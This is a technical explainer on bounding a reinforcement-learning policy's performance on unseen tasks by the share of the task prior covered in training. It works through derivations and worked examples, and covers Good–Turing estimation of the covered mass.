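# Bounding a policy's performance on unseen tasks by the share of tasks its training covered

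## The setting and the quantity to be bounded

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. It usually trains on only some of the situations it will later face. For example, a game-playing agent trains on some levels and then plays others, and a language model trains on a set of mathematics problems and then gets new ones from users. A coverage bound is a limit on how far the program's average reward across all situations can fall below its average in training. If the training situations make up 80% of what the program will meet, only the remaining 20% can pull the overall average below the training average, so a good training average guarantees a minimum for the overall average.

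How much the bound guarantees depends on which tasks performance is averaged over. Some researchers report average test performance over all tasks, including those covered in training, while others report it over unseen tasks only. "Coverage" here means the share of tasks that training covered, but the term has other established meanings in neighbouring literature that are easy to confuse with this one.

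### A single task

The usual mathematical model of one decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once these are known, earlier states and actions don't affect what comes next. A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each state.

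The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Returns vary from run to run because the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices can all be random, so one normally works with the expected return, which is the average over this randomness.

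The return range, G, is the difference between the highest and lowest possible return on a task. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so G = 1/(1 − γ). Chen and colleagues call this quantity the effective horizon, and it is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. If rewards run from −r to r instead, G = 2r/(1 − γ). The true range is often much smaller than these formulas give. In a game whose only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, no return can exceed 1, so G is 1 for any γ.

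G matters because it limits how much return a policy can lose on any one task. All tasks therefore need to share a scale. If returns run from 0 to 1 on one task and from −5 to −4 on another, each task has a range of 1, but a policy's return can fall by up to 6 between them, so G has to be 6.

### A family of tasks

A task is one environment with its own dynamics, starting states and rewards, such as one level of a game or one prompt with a checkable answer. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* ("zero-shot" means the policy gets no further training on the test tasks), Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) model many tasks together as a contextual MDP, which adds a label, the context, to an ordinary MDP. The context might be a level's random seed, an ID number or a list of physical parameters. It stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about the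 task except the set of available actions. In one of their examples, the contexts are patients, who respond differently to the same treatment, so generalising to a new patient means generalising to a new context.

The task prior p is a probability distribution over the contexts, where p(i) is the probability that the next task the policy encounters is task i. Training has access only to a subset of the tasks, the training set S. The covered mass M is the total probability of the tasks in S, which is the chance that a task drawn from p is in S. To get the distribution for the problem restricted to S, Kirk and colleagues set the probability of every task outside S to zero and divide the rest by M (which they write as Z), so that the probabilities sum to one. This renormalised training distribution keeps the relative frequencies of the training tasks the same as under p.

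What counts as a single task is partly a choice, and M depends on it. In a dice game with one board, if the dice are part of the task's dynamics, there is only one task, so training covers it and M = 1. If every sequence of rolls is a separate task, any feasible amount of training covers almost none of them. Kirk and colleagues treat this kind of randomness as part of the task, arguing that nobody controls it in the real world.

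Writing R(i) for the policy's expected return on task i, there are three averages to keep apart:

- The training return, J_train, is the sum of p(i) · R(i) over the tasks in S, divided by M.
- The full return, J_all, is the sum of p(i) · R(i) over all tasks.
- The uncovered return, J_new, is the sum of p(i) · R(i) over the tasks outside S, divided by 1 − M.

*A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) writes η for the training return, ζ for the full return and M for the covered mass. *Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also uses η and ζ but writes Z for the covered mass. It also defines the distribution used for J_new, which is p restricted to the tasks outside S and divided by 1 − Z.

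All three averages describe the finished policy, and their weights come from p. Many training procedures do not sample tasks in the proportions of p. A curriculum, for example, may give extra time to hard levels. Kirk and colleagues have a separate category for algorithms like this, which change the mix of tasks during training but stay inside the training set. The score such an algorithm logs during training is an average with different weights, so it can be above or below J_train.

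### Four tasks, worked through

In a small example, there are four tasks, A, B, C and D, and training uses A and B. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so G = 1.

| Task | Prior p | In training set? | Share of training distribution | Share of uncovered tasks | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | yes | 0.625 | – | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | yes | 0.375 | – | 0.8 |
| C | 0.15 | no | – | 0.75 | 0.4 |
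| D | 0.05 | no | – | 0.25 | 0.0 |

The covered mass is M = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The training return is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.8625. The average return in a log with equal weights on A and B would be 0.85. The full return is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.75, and the uncovered return is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3.

So the policy loses 0.1125 when it moves from the training tasks to the whole prior. This difference, J_train − J_all, is the quantity to be bounded. We can compute it in the example because the table lists all four returns. In practice, the returns on C and D are unknown, and the aim is to bound the loss using only J_train, M and G.

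Procgen is the real counterpart among games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a set of 16 games in which a program generates each level from a seed. Agents train on a finite set of levels. The paper rescales each game's returns so that they almost always fall between 0 and 1, which makes G roughly 1.

The language-model counterpart comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026). In one of its experiments, the training set is 456,285 mathematics questions. Software gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so the average return is the accuracy and G is 1.

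The two cases differ in what we know about p. A level generator specifies its own distribution over seeds. For mathematics questions, p is determined by whatever process produced the questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume only that their training prompts are independent draws from p.

### Three evaluation questions

A policy's performance at test time can be defined in at least three ways, and the four-task policy scores differently under each.

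J_all is the policy's performance on test tasks drawn from the whole prior p, including some it has already trained on. In the example, J_all is 0.75. This is the right number for someone who will deploy the policy on the same mix of tasks that p describes, where familiar tasks recur and doing well on them is useful.

The policy's performance on unseen tasks alone is J_new, which is 0.3 here. This quantity helps show whether the policy has learned a skill or memorised its training tasks. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues draw the same distinction for classifiers (programs that assign labels to inputs) in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*. Their "i.i.d. error" allows test cases to repeat training cases, while their "off-training-set error" excludes repeats. They note that ordinary learning theory bounds the i.i.d. error, but the everyday sense of "generalisation" is closer to the off-training-set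 error.

They also prove that the two errors differ by at most the probability that a new case is already in the training sample. Similarly, the returns J_all and J_new differ by at most M times G. In the example, the difference is 0.45 and the limit is 0.8.

The distinction between J_all and J_new hardly matters when M, the share of the prior that training covers, is tiny, which probably explains why people so often ignore it. Cobbe and colleagues describe their own test both as the "full distribution of levels" and as "held out" levels. Their supply of levels is nearly infinite, so the chance of drawing a training level is negligible and the two descriptions give nearly the same number. But a coverage bound is weakest when M is tiny. When M is large enough for the bound to be useful, J_all and J_new can be far apart, so one has to say which is meant.

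A coverage bound applies to J_all. Covered mass alone gives no guarantee about J_new, because even with M fixed at 0.8 and J_train at 0.8625, the policy's returns on C and D could both be 0 or both be 1.

Finally, one can ask how the policy performs on tasks from another distribution, q. If an evaluator gives all four tasks equal weight, the policy scores (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.0)/4 = 0.525. If the evaluator tests only on D, the policy scores 0. Neither result contradicts a J_all of 0.75. The classic real example is training in simulation for use on a physical robot, since the simulated and physical tasks are different populations. Zhu and colleagues' main guarantee covers new prompts from the distribution that supplied the training prompts. For a different target distribution, they require a fresh set of questions from it, with answers.

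The same ambiguity affects the "generalisation gap", which Kirk and colleagues define as the return on the training tasks minus the return on the test tasks. For the four-task policy, the gap is 0.1125 if the test covers the whole prior and 0.5625 if it covers only the unseen tasks. The gap can also be negative if the uncovered tasks are easy. Kirk and colleagues warn against using the gap as the only measure of progress, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on all tasks and will probably have a gap of about zero. A limit on J_train − J_all is therefore useful only if J_train is also good.

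Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees about learning performance from the structure of a contextual MDP alone. They do not prove this, but the reason is that one can always design a family in which the uncovered tasks have nothing in common with the covered ones. A coverage bound does not overcome this difficulty. It assumes nothing about the uncovered tasks, allows the policy to do as badly on them as G permits, and relies entirely on those tasks being improbable.

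### Other things called coverage

In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, coverage usually refers to states and actions within one task. Chen and colleagues measure it with the "single-policy concentrability coefficient". For each state-action pair, they divide the share of (discounted) time that the best policy spends there by the pair's share of the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 20% of its time making a certain move in a certain position, and that pair makes up only 5% of the data, the coefficient is at least 4. A value near 1 means that the data resemble an expert's play.

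Older results require stronger coverage, with data on everything that any policy might reach. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to this theory, shows how demanding that is using Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy, so the amount of data required grows with the number of positions.

One could include the task label in the state, as a contextual MDP formally does, so that an uncovered task is a block of states with no data. The concentrability coefficient and M would still behave very differently. In the four-task example, the best policy would spend some of its time in C and D, but a dataset from A and B has no data on either, so the coefficient is infinite, while M is 0.8. The coefficient is a maximum over ratios and M is a sum of probabilities, so missing a rare task can make the coefficient infinite while changing M only slightly.

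Task A also counts as covered even if the policy practised on it without visiting half of its rooms. The weakness then appears as a lower J_train, provided we measure J_train by running the finished policy on A from its real starting states.

In work on language models, coverage often refers to whether a model's samples include good answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the fraction of problems that at least one of the model's attempts solves, so it rises with the number of attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. Its formal measure is the probability that a response drawn from a reference distribution is at least N times more likely under that distribution than under the model, so lower values mean better coverage.

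Neither quantity depends on which problems are in the training set S. A model may fail every attempt at a problem it trained on and still solve one outside S on the fortieth attempt.

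## Deriving the bound from covered probability mass

Deriving the bound on J_train − J_all takes a few lines of algebra and requires training tasks to follow the renormalised training distribution, with probability p(i)/M for each task i in S. Xie and Zhang state this as an assumption. Xie and colleagues make the same assumption, explaining that they do not know the exact training distribution and that normalising p over the training set seems the natural guess.

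Training tasks lie in S by definition, so the assumption only adds that training keeps the relative frequencies of p. M must also be greater than zero. This fails if tasks differ by a continuous parameter, such as a friction coefficient drawn from an interval, because any finite list of training tasks then has probability zero under p, and p cannot be renormalised over S.

### The identity and the bound

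J_all is the sum of p(i) · R(i) over all tasks. Split it into the tasks in S and the tasks outside. The sum over S equals M · J_train, since J_train is that same sum divided by M. The sum over the other tasks equals (1 − M) · J_new for the same reason. So

J_all = M · J_train + (1 − M) · J_new

and subtracting both sides from J_train gives

J_train − J_all = (1 − M) · (J_train − J_new).

These are equalities. The loss is the probability mass that training did not cover, multiplied by how much worse the policy does on the uncovered tasks than on the covered ones. For the four-task policy, with M = 0.8, J_train = 0.8625 and J_new = 0.3, the loss is (1 − 0.8) × (0.8625 − 0.3) = 0.1125, which matches the direct calculation of 0.8625 − 0.75.

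In practice nobody knows J_new, so the bound puts in the worst case. J_train and J_new are both averages of returns that lie in a range of width G, so they differ by at most G, and

J_train − J_all ≤ (1 − M) · G.

With G = 1, the four-task policy's J_all is at least 0.8625 − 0.2 = 0.6625. By the same reasoning, J_all can exceed J_train by at most (1 − M) · G.

Knowing J_train gives a slightly higher floor. If returns are never negative, J_new is at least zero, and the identity gives J_all ≥ M · J_train, which is 0.69 in the example. This floor exceeds the earlier one by (1 − M) times the difference between the highest possible return and J_train, here 0.2 × 0.1375 = 0.0275, so the two are equal only for a policy with a perfect training score.

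Another advantage of M · J_train is that adding a task to S can never lower it, because it is the sum of p(i) · R(i) over S. The floor that uses G can fall when we add a task. For example, adding task D, on which the policy scores 0, raises M to 0.85 and lowers J_train to about 0.812. That floor then drops from 0.6625 to 0.6618, although we have only learned the return on one more task.

### Renormalisation and missing tasks

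Xie and Zhang's version of the bound is

J_all ≥ J_train − 2 · r_max · (1 − M)/(1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest size of any single reward on any task, covered or not. Their proof takes a different route and shows where the factor of 2 comes from.

For a single task i, no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, so R(i) lies between −B and B, where B = r_max/(1 − γ).

The next step is to write J_all − J_train as one sum and collect the terms for each task. A covered task has weight p(i) in J_all and p(i)/M in J_train, so its weight in the difference is p(i) · (1 − 1/M), which is negative or zero. An uncovered task has weight p(i) in J_all and zero in J_train, so its weight in the difference is p(i). The difference is therefore the sum of a renormalisation part from the covered tasks and a missing-task part from the uncovered tasks.

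Finally, they bound the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of the parts. The covered tasks have total probability M, and renormalising multiplies their weights by 1/M (1.25 in the example), so the renormalisation part is at most (1/M − 1) · M · B = (1 − M) · B. The uncovered tasks have total probability 1 − M, so the missing-task part is also at most (1 − M) · B. Adding the two bounds gives the penalty in the theorem, 2 · (1 − M) · B.

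For the four-task policy, the renormalisation part is 0.69 − 0.8625 = −0.1725 and the missing-task part is +0.06. They partly cancel, leaving −0.1125. The bound ignores this cancellation because it adds the absolute values of the two parts. If we know only that returns are at most 1 in absolute value, then B = 1, each part could be as large as 0.2 in absolute value, and the lower bound is 0.8625 − 0.4 = 0.4625.

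| What we use | Formula for the floor | Floor on J_all |
|---|---|---|
| Returns are at most 1 in size | J_train − 2(1 − M) | 0.4625 |
| Returns span a range of G = 1 | J_train − (1 − M)G | 0.6625 |
| Returns are never negative | M · J_train | 0.69 |
| All four returns (unknown in practice) | the sum of p(i) · R(i) | 0.75 |

The factor of 2 is needed when rewards can range from −r_max to r_max, because a policy may then collect positive returns on covered tasks and negative returns on the rest. In that case the two parts act in the same direction and G = 2r_max/(1 − γ), so the theorem is exactly the (1 − M) · G bound. The theorem is loose only when all returns have the same sign, because it then allows for returns of the opposite sign, which cannot occur.

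We can fix this by subtracting a constant from every return, which changes J_train and J_all equally and so leaves their difference unchanged. For example, if returns run from 0 to 1, subtracting 0.5 makes them run from −0.5 to 0.5. B then drops to 0.5, and the same proof gives a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

The formula can also overstate the penalty by much more than a factor of 2, because B assumes a reward of r_max at every step forever. For the game whose only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, with M = 0.8 and γ = 0.999 (the value Xie and Zhang use in their experiments), the formula gives a penalty of 400, while using the true range of returns gives 0.2.

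Xie and colleagues repeat the argument inside a longer proof, working with the average discounted reward per step and dividing by 1 − γ at the end. Their tasks are all the same game drawn in different visual styles, but this part of the proof would also hold for tasks with nothing in common.

Xie and Zhang point out that M is fixed once the training set is, so training can raise the floor only by raising J_train. They conclude that a procedure that never lowers J_train never lowers the floor. That is correct, but J_all can fall while the floor rises. Suppose an update raises the four-task policy's returns on A and B by 0.05 each and drops its return on C from 0.4 to 0. The floor, M · J_train, rises from 0.69 to 0.73, while J_all falls from 0.75 to 0.73.

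### Uncovered mass as a distance

The uncovered mass, 1 − M, is also the total variation distance between p and the renormalised training distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (Bshouty, 2020) collects the standard lemmas about it that we need.

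The event "the task is outside S" has probability 1 − M under p and 0 under the training distribution, so the total variation distance between them is at least 1 − M. It is also at most 1 − M, because restricting p to S changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − M. (This is the coverage bound with a "return" of 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.) By another of Bshouty's lemmas, if a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. Rescaling from a range of 1 to a range of G gives (1 − M) · G, which proves the bound a second way.

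The distance is also half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. From p to the training distribution, the probability of A rises by 0.125 and that of B by 0.075, while that of C falls by 0.15 and that of D by 0.05. The gains and the losses each total 0.2, which is 1 − M. In their proof, Xie and Zhang add the two totals to get 0.4 and multiply by the largest absolute value a return can have. The total variation argument instead multiplies 0.2 by the range of returns.

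No weighting of the tasks in S gets closer to p than this, because any distribution confined to S gives probability 0 to the tasks outside S, so its distance from p is at least 1 − M.

### Why the policy's complexity does not matter

The derivation uses only the policy's returns R(i), and the identity holds for any list of returns. The bound therefore applies whether the policy has ten parameters or billions, and even if it is a lookup table that stores the best moves for every training level. It also applies to a policy that was chosen from a million candidates because it had the highest training return.

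Most generalisation bounds can't provide this. Zhu and colleagues' bound for language models, for example, uses a model's accuracy on a sample of prompts to bound its accuracy on the whole distribution. If the model is chosen in advance and the sample is large, the two accuracies are probably close. But training chooses the model using the sample, and among a great many possible models, some will do well on those prompts by luck.

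Zhu and colleagues therefore prove a statement about all models at once. They fix a small total probability that the statement is wrong and divide it among the models according to the length of each model's shortest description. Each extra bit halves a model's share. A smaller share requires a wider margin of error, so the guarantee is weaker for models that are harder to compress.

The coverage bound doesn't need this, because it infers nothing about uncovered tasks from covered ones. J_train is the policy's true average over all of S, and the bound assigns the worst possible return to every task outside S. It therefore holds even if the policy has memorised S completely. However, it is informative only when M is large, whereas Zhu and colleagues' guarantee can be informative even if no training prompt ever comes up again.

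If J_train has to be estimated, some statistics is still needed, since both the policy and its environment may be random. But this is a much easier problem. After training, one can freeze the policy and run it on tasks drawn from the training distribution. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of 10,000 independent runs has at most a 5% chance of overstating J_train by more than 0.013, however complicated the policy is.

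### A case that attains the bound

No proof can bring the penalty below (1 − M) · G without further assumptions. Two very simple policies are enough to show this.

In a one-step version of the example, the four tasks keep their probabilities, and the policy observes which task it is in and presses left or right. Pressing left gives a reward of 1 on A and B and 0 on C and D, and pressing right gives the reverse. One policy always presses left, and another presses left on A and B and right on C and D. Both have a training return of 1. The second policy also has J_all = 1, but the always-left policy has J_all = 0.8. Its loss is exactly (1 − M) · G = 0.2, so no smaller penalty would hold in general.

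Someone who watches the two policies only on A and B can't tell them apart. Preferring the simpler policy wouldn't help, since that is the one that fails.

Xie and Zhang's penalty is exact in a similar case, where the payoffs are 1 and −1 and the same choice comes up at every step forever. The always-left policy has return 1/(1 − γ) on A and B and −1/(1 − γ) on C and D. Its loss is 0.4/(1 − γ), the most the theorem allows.

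Both examples have a perfect training return. If J_train is lower, no policy can lose the full (1 − M) · G, because its return on the uncovered tasks can fall below J_train by less than G. For J_train = 0.8625 and returns from 0 to 1, the worst case is a return of 0 on C and D, which gives J_new = 0.69. A stronger guarantee requires an assumption or measurement that connects the uncovered tasks to the covered ones.

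### Falling short of the best policy

We need a regret version of the bound to show how much better another policy could have done, because a floor on J_all doesn't show this. Regret on one task is the best achievable return minus the policy's return, but here we compare the policy with the single policy that has the highest J_all.

Suppose the trained policy's J_train is within ε of the highest that any policy achieves. Writing "best" for the policy with the highest J_all and applying the identity to both policies,

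J_all(best) − J_all(trained) = M · [J_train(best) − J_train(trained)] + (1 − M) · [J_new(best) − J_new(trained)].

The difference in training returns is at most ε, because the trained policy is within ε of every policy on the training distribution, including this one. The difference in uncovered returns is at most G. So the trained policy falls short of the best by at most

M · ε + (1 − M) · G.

If some policy scores 1 on all four tasks of the original example, then ε = 1 − 0.8625 = 0.1375 and the limit is 0.11 + 0.2 = 0.31, compared with an actual shortfall of 0.25. Applying the coverage bound to each policy separately and combining the results would give ε + 2(1 − M) · G = 0.5375, which counts the uncovered tasks twice.

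Better optimisation shrinks only the ε term. A policy that is perfect on the training distribution can still fall (1 − M) · G short of the best, as the always-left policy does, and further training on S is not guaranteed to reduce this gap.

### Performance on unseen tasks alone

Even a high covered mass M puts no limit on J_new. If A and B made up 99% of the prior, the always-left policy would still score 0 on unseen tasks and the other policy 1. A larger M makes failures on new tasks rarer, but it doesn't make the policy better at them.

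Measuring J_all separately can help bound J_new. Roos and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rate on unseen cases is at most its overall error rate divided by 1 − M. The same holds for returns, with the distance below the highest possible return in place of the error rate. Suppose M = 0.8 and a test on tasks drawn from p gives J_all = 0.98, with a maximum of 1. The policy is 0.02 below the maximum overall, so it is at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 below it on unseen tasks, and J_new is at least 0.9.

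The coverage bound can't replace that test. Even with a perfect training return, it guarantees only J_all ≥ 0.8, which is 0.2 below the maximum. Dividing that gap by 0.2 gives 1, so the bound implies only that J_new ≥ 0.

This connects to an older dispute about the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which some people have taken to show that, without prior assumptions, training error is uninformative about performance on unseen cases. Roos and colleagues accept the theorems but think this reading is too pessimistic, because error on unseen cases is close to ordinary error when M, the probability covered by the training sample, is small. Their argument doesn't help when the coverage bound is strong, because M is then large.

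### When training uses other weights

The clearest examples of training with weights other than the renormalised prior come from language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the prompt has no effect on the model. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model not yet trained with GRPO, eight attempts at each of 37,970 mathematics prompts. The model was always right or always wrong on 51.4% of them. So even when GRPO samples prompts uniformly, about half of them may contribute nothing at the start. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, among the other prompts, GRPO gives less weight to easy and hard ones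 than to moderately difficult ones.

Other methods change which prompts the model gets. Koyluoglu's own method predicts which difficulty levels currently produce a mix of right and wrong answers, and samples from those. POLARIS, which Koyluoglu also describes, removes prompts that the model already solves eight times out of eight, and later any with accuracy above 0.9. The training run in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) used similar filters, which raised the minimum difficulty as the model improved.

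The bound still holds, because it applies to every policy and the weights used in training only affect which policy training produces. But mistaking the logged average for J_train can make the floor look too high. Suppose a policy scores 0 on 30% of the renormalised training distribution and 0.9 on the rest. Then J_train = 0.63, and with M = 0.8 the floor is 0.504. If the training program drops the prompts that score 0, the logged average is 0.9, which would give a floor of 0.72 even though J_all could be as low as 0.504.

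The safest remedy is to run the finished policy on the tasks in S and weight the results by p. The derivation requires only that we know the policy's average return on S, so the policy need not have trained on every task there. Training may never reach much of the pool. At Koyluoglu's budgets, the average prompt came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times in a run of 250 steps. The unused prompts can stay in S as long as the final evaluation includes them.

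If only the log is available but its weights are known, J_all is at least the logged average minus G times the total variation distance between the log's weights and p. With equal weights on A and B, both tasks still have at least as much weight as under p, so the distance stays at 0.2 and the lower bound is 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. If a curriculum spends 90% of its time on B, the weight on A falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the distance rises to 0.6, and the lower bound drops to 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21.

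Re-evaluating the policy isn't enough for the regret version, because training with the wrong weights can produce the wrong policy. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to see in advance. If the curriculum concentrates on difficult conditions, the car will encounter a lot of ice in training and may learn to drive slowly in all weather.

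Suppose 5% of roads are icy, fast driving scores 1 on dry roads and 0 on ice, and slow driving scores 0.7 on both. Under p, driving fast averages 0.95 and driving slowly averages 0.7. Under a curriculum that is half ice, driving fast averages only 0.5, so training produces a policy that drives slowly. That policy is optimal for the curriculum but scores 0.25 below the best policy under p. Training covered both kinds of road, so M = 1, and assuming ε = 0 would have led to a prediction of no shortfall.

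Jiang and colleagues show that, if training includes every task that p does, reweighting the tasks changes the best policy only when the policy's observations don't reveal which task it is in. A car that could see the ice would slow down for it and drive fast elsewhere, whatever the mix of tasks in training. Their remedy keeps the curriculum but updates the policy on simulated outcomes, sampled with the probabilities that p implies given the policy's observations so far.

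## Estimating the covered mass of a training set

The coverage bound requires a value for M. If we know p, we find M by adding the probabilities of the tasks in S, counting repeated tasks once. If there are N equally likely tasks, M is the number of distinct training tasks divided by N.

More often nobody knows p, but the training tasks came from it, as when a company trains on questions its users sent in. We can then estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next task drawn from p has not been drawn before. If the policy trains on every task drawn so far, the missing mass is 1 − M.

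### The expected missing mass

Suppose the training set consists of n independent draws from p. One draw misses task i with probability 1 − p(i), so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p(i))^n. A missed task adds p(i) to the missing mass, and a task that came up adds nothing. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum over all tasks of

p(i) · (1 − p(i))^n.

Tasks with a probability of about 1/n contribute the most to this sum. A much more common task adds little because n draws almost never miss it, and a much rarer task adds little because its probability is tiny.

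With 1,000 equally likely tasks, the sum is 0.999^n. After 500 draws, about 61% of the probability is missing, so M is about 0.39. This is less than 0.5 because some draws repeat earlier tasks. After 3,000 draws, about 5% is missing, and with G = 1 the coverage bound limits the loss to about 0.05.

A long-tailed prior behaves very differently. Suppose there are infinitely many tasks and the i-th most common has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

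| Draws | Missing mass, 1,000 equally likely tasks | Missing mass, long-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 4.0% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.9% |

Coverage starts out much better under the long-tailed prior than with equally likely tasks. On average, 500 draws include only about 39 distinct tasks, but those make up 96% of the probability. The missing mass then shrinks slowly, because there are always more rare tasks. It is roughly 0.89/√n after n draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. With equally likely tasks, about 700 more draws halve it.

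### The Good–Turing estimate

That formula requires p, but the Good–Turing estimate does not. It is the number of tasks that came up exactly once, divided by n. According to *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* (2021), the method was invented to break the Enigma code in the Second World War.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) presents the Good–Turing estimate as a leave-one-out test. The test removes one draw from the sample and checks whether its task appears among the other n − 1. The task is absent only if it came up exactly once in the full sample. Because the draws are independent, the removed draw can be treated as a new draw from p, so the check is a fair trial of whether the next task will be new. Averaging the results over all n draws gives the estimate.

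Each trial uses a sample of n − 1 draws, so the estimate of the missing mass is on average slightly too high for a sample of n. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) shows that the excess is at most 1/n. This error is safe because it leads to an underestimate of M.

For the 1,000 equally likely tasks, we expect about 304 to come up exactly once in 500 draws, so the estimated missing mass is 304/500, or 0.61. In 3,000 draws we expect about 149, which gives 0.05. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed close to the true missing mass for two priors over 100 items, one uniform and one in which each item was 5% less likely than the one before.

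### How large the error can be

An estimate from a single sample can be wrong by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error after n draws, for the worst possible prior, between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 0.035 after 500 draws and 0.014 after 3,000.

For a guarantee on J_all, we want an upper limit on the missing mass that holds with high confidence. We can build one from two facts:

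- The missing mass exceeds its own average by ε or more with probability at most e^(−ε²n), a result that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes from earlier work.
- Changing one draw changes the number of tasks seen once by at most 2. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent draws, the Good–Turing estimate therefore falls t or more below its average with probability at most e^(−nt²/2).

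If we allow each of these a 2.5% chance of going wrong, then with 95% confidence

1 − M ≤ (tasks seen once)/n + 4.64/√n.

With 3,000 draws and 149 tasks seen once, the upper limit on the uncovered mass is 0.050 + 0.085 = 0.135, so M is at least 0.865. With 500 draws and 304 tasks seen once, the same formula gives a lower bound on M of only about 0.18, although the true value is around 0.39.

This bound holds for every prior, so it is conservative for most of them. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) reviews sharper bounds, which help most when the missing mass is very small. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes an estimator with less bias than Good–Turing, but the improvement would hardly matter for a coverage bound, since Good–Turing's bias at 3,000 draws is already below 0.0004.

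### When the estimate misleads

Good–Turing estimates the unseen probability mass under the distribution that produced the draws. *NOVA* (2026), which is about AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, stresses that the estimate applies to the generator's current output distribution. If the training tasks were selected for difficulty, for example, they are no longer draws from p, so the estimate does not apply to p.

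The missing mass is easy to misestimate in reinforcement learning, where an agent that trains on 500 levels may play each of them thousands of times. If we count episodes as draws, no level has come up exactly once and the estimated missing mass is 0. That is correct for the renormalised training distribution, but it does not measure the missing mass under p.

Deleting repeated questions, as many people do when preparing datasets, causes the opposite mistake. Every question then appears once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the uncovered share is 1, even if the questions cover 90% of what users ask. The estimate requires the counts from before the duplicates were deleted.

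The estimate can also have a large relative error even when its absolute error is small. Suppose one task has probability 0.999 and another has 0.001. About 90% of the time, 100 draws will all be the common task, and the estimate will be 0 when the true value is 0.001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator gets the ratio right for every prior, however large the sample. Long-tailed priors are easier. For priors with a power-law tail, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that Good–Turing converges about as fast as any estimator can.

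An estimate of M with a small absolute error is usually enough for the coverage bound, because the penalty is (1 − M) · G. It is not enough for the limit on J_new that divides by 1 − M, because any relative error in 1 − M carries over to the limit.

If we can still draw tasks from p, we can estimate M more simply by drawing more and counting how many are already in S. But we could also run the policy on those tasks and estimate J_all directly, without a coverage bound. So estimating M is mostly useful when we can't draw fresh tasks, or when we can check whether they are in S but can't score the policy on them, as with questions that have no answer key.

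### Continuous priors and the size of a task

If p is continuous, as with the friction coefficient mentioned earlier, every finite training set has M = 0, however large it is. Good–Turing gives the same answer. No two draws match, so every sampled task appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is 1.

One can get almost any other value of M by dividing the range into bins and calling each bin a task. Suppose friction is uniform between 0 and 1 and training uses 500 random values. For the same policy, M is about 99.3% with 100 equal bins, 4.9% with 10,000, and 0.05% with a million.

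Coarser tasks raise M but make J_train harder to know. If a task is a whole bin, R(i) is the policy's average return over the entire bin, and running the policy at the one or two training values inside it doesn't measure that average. One could assume that nearby friction values give similar returns, and Yi and *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) both extend Good–Turing to count what lies near the sample, but this adds an assumption about similarity that the basic bound doesn't need.

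In games, too, the covered share depends on what counts as a task. In CoinRun, where a character runs and jumps towards a coin, *Network Randomization* (2019) counts 34 visual themes for backgrounds, 6 for the ground, 5 for the character and 9 for obstacles, which makes 9,180 combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, 500 random levels cover about 5% of them and almost certainly include all 34 backgrounds. If every level is its own task, 500 levels cover almost none of the tasks.

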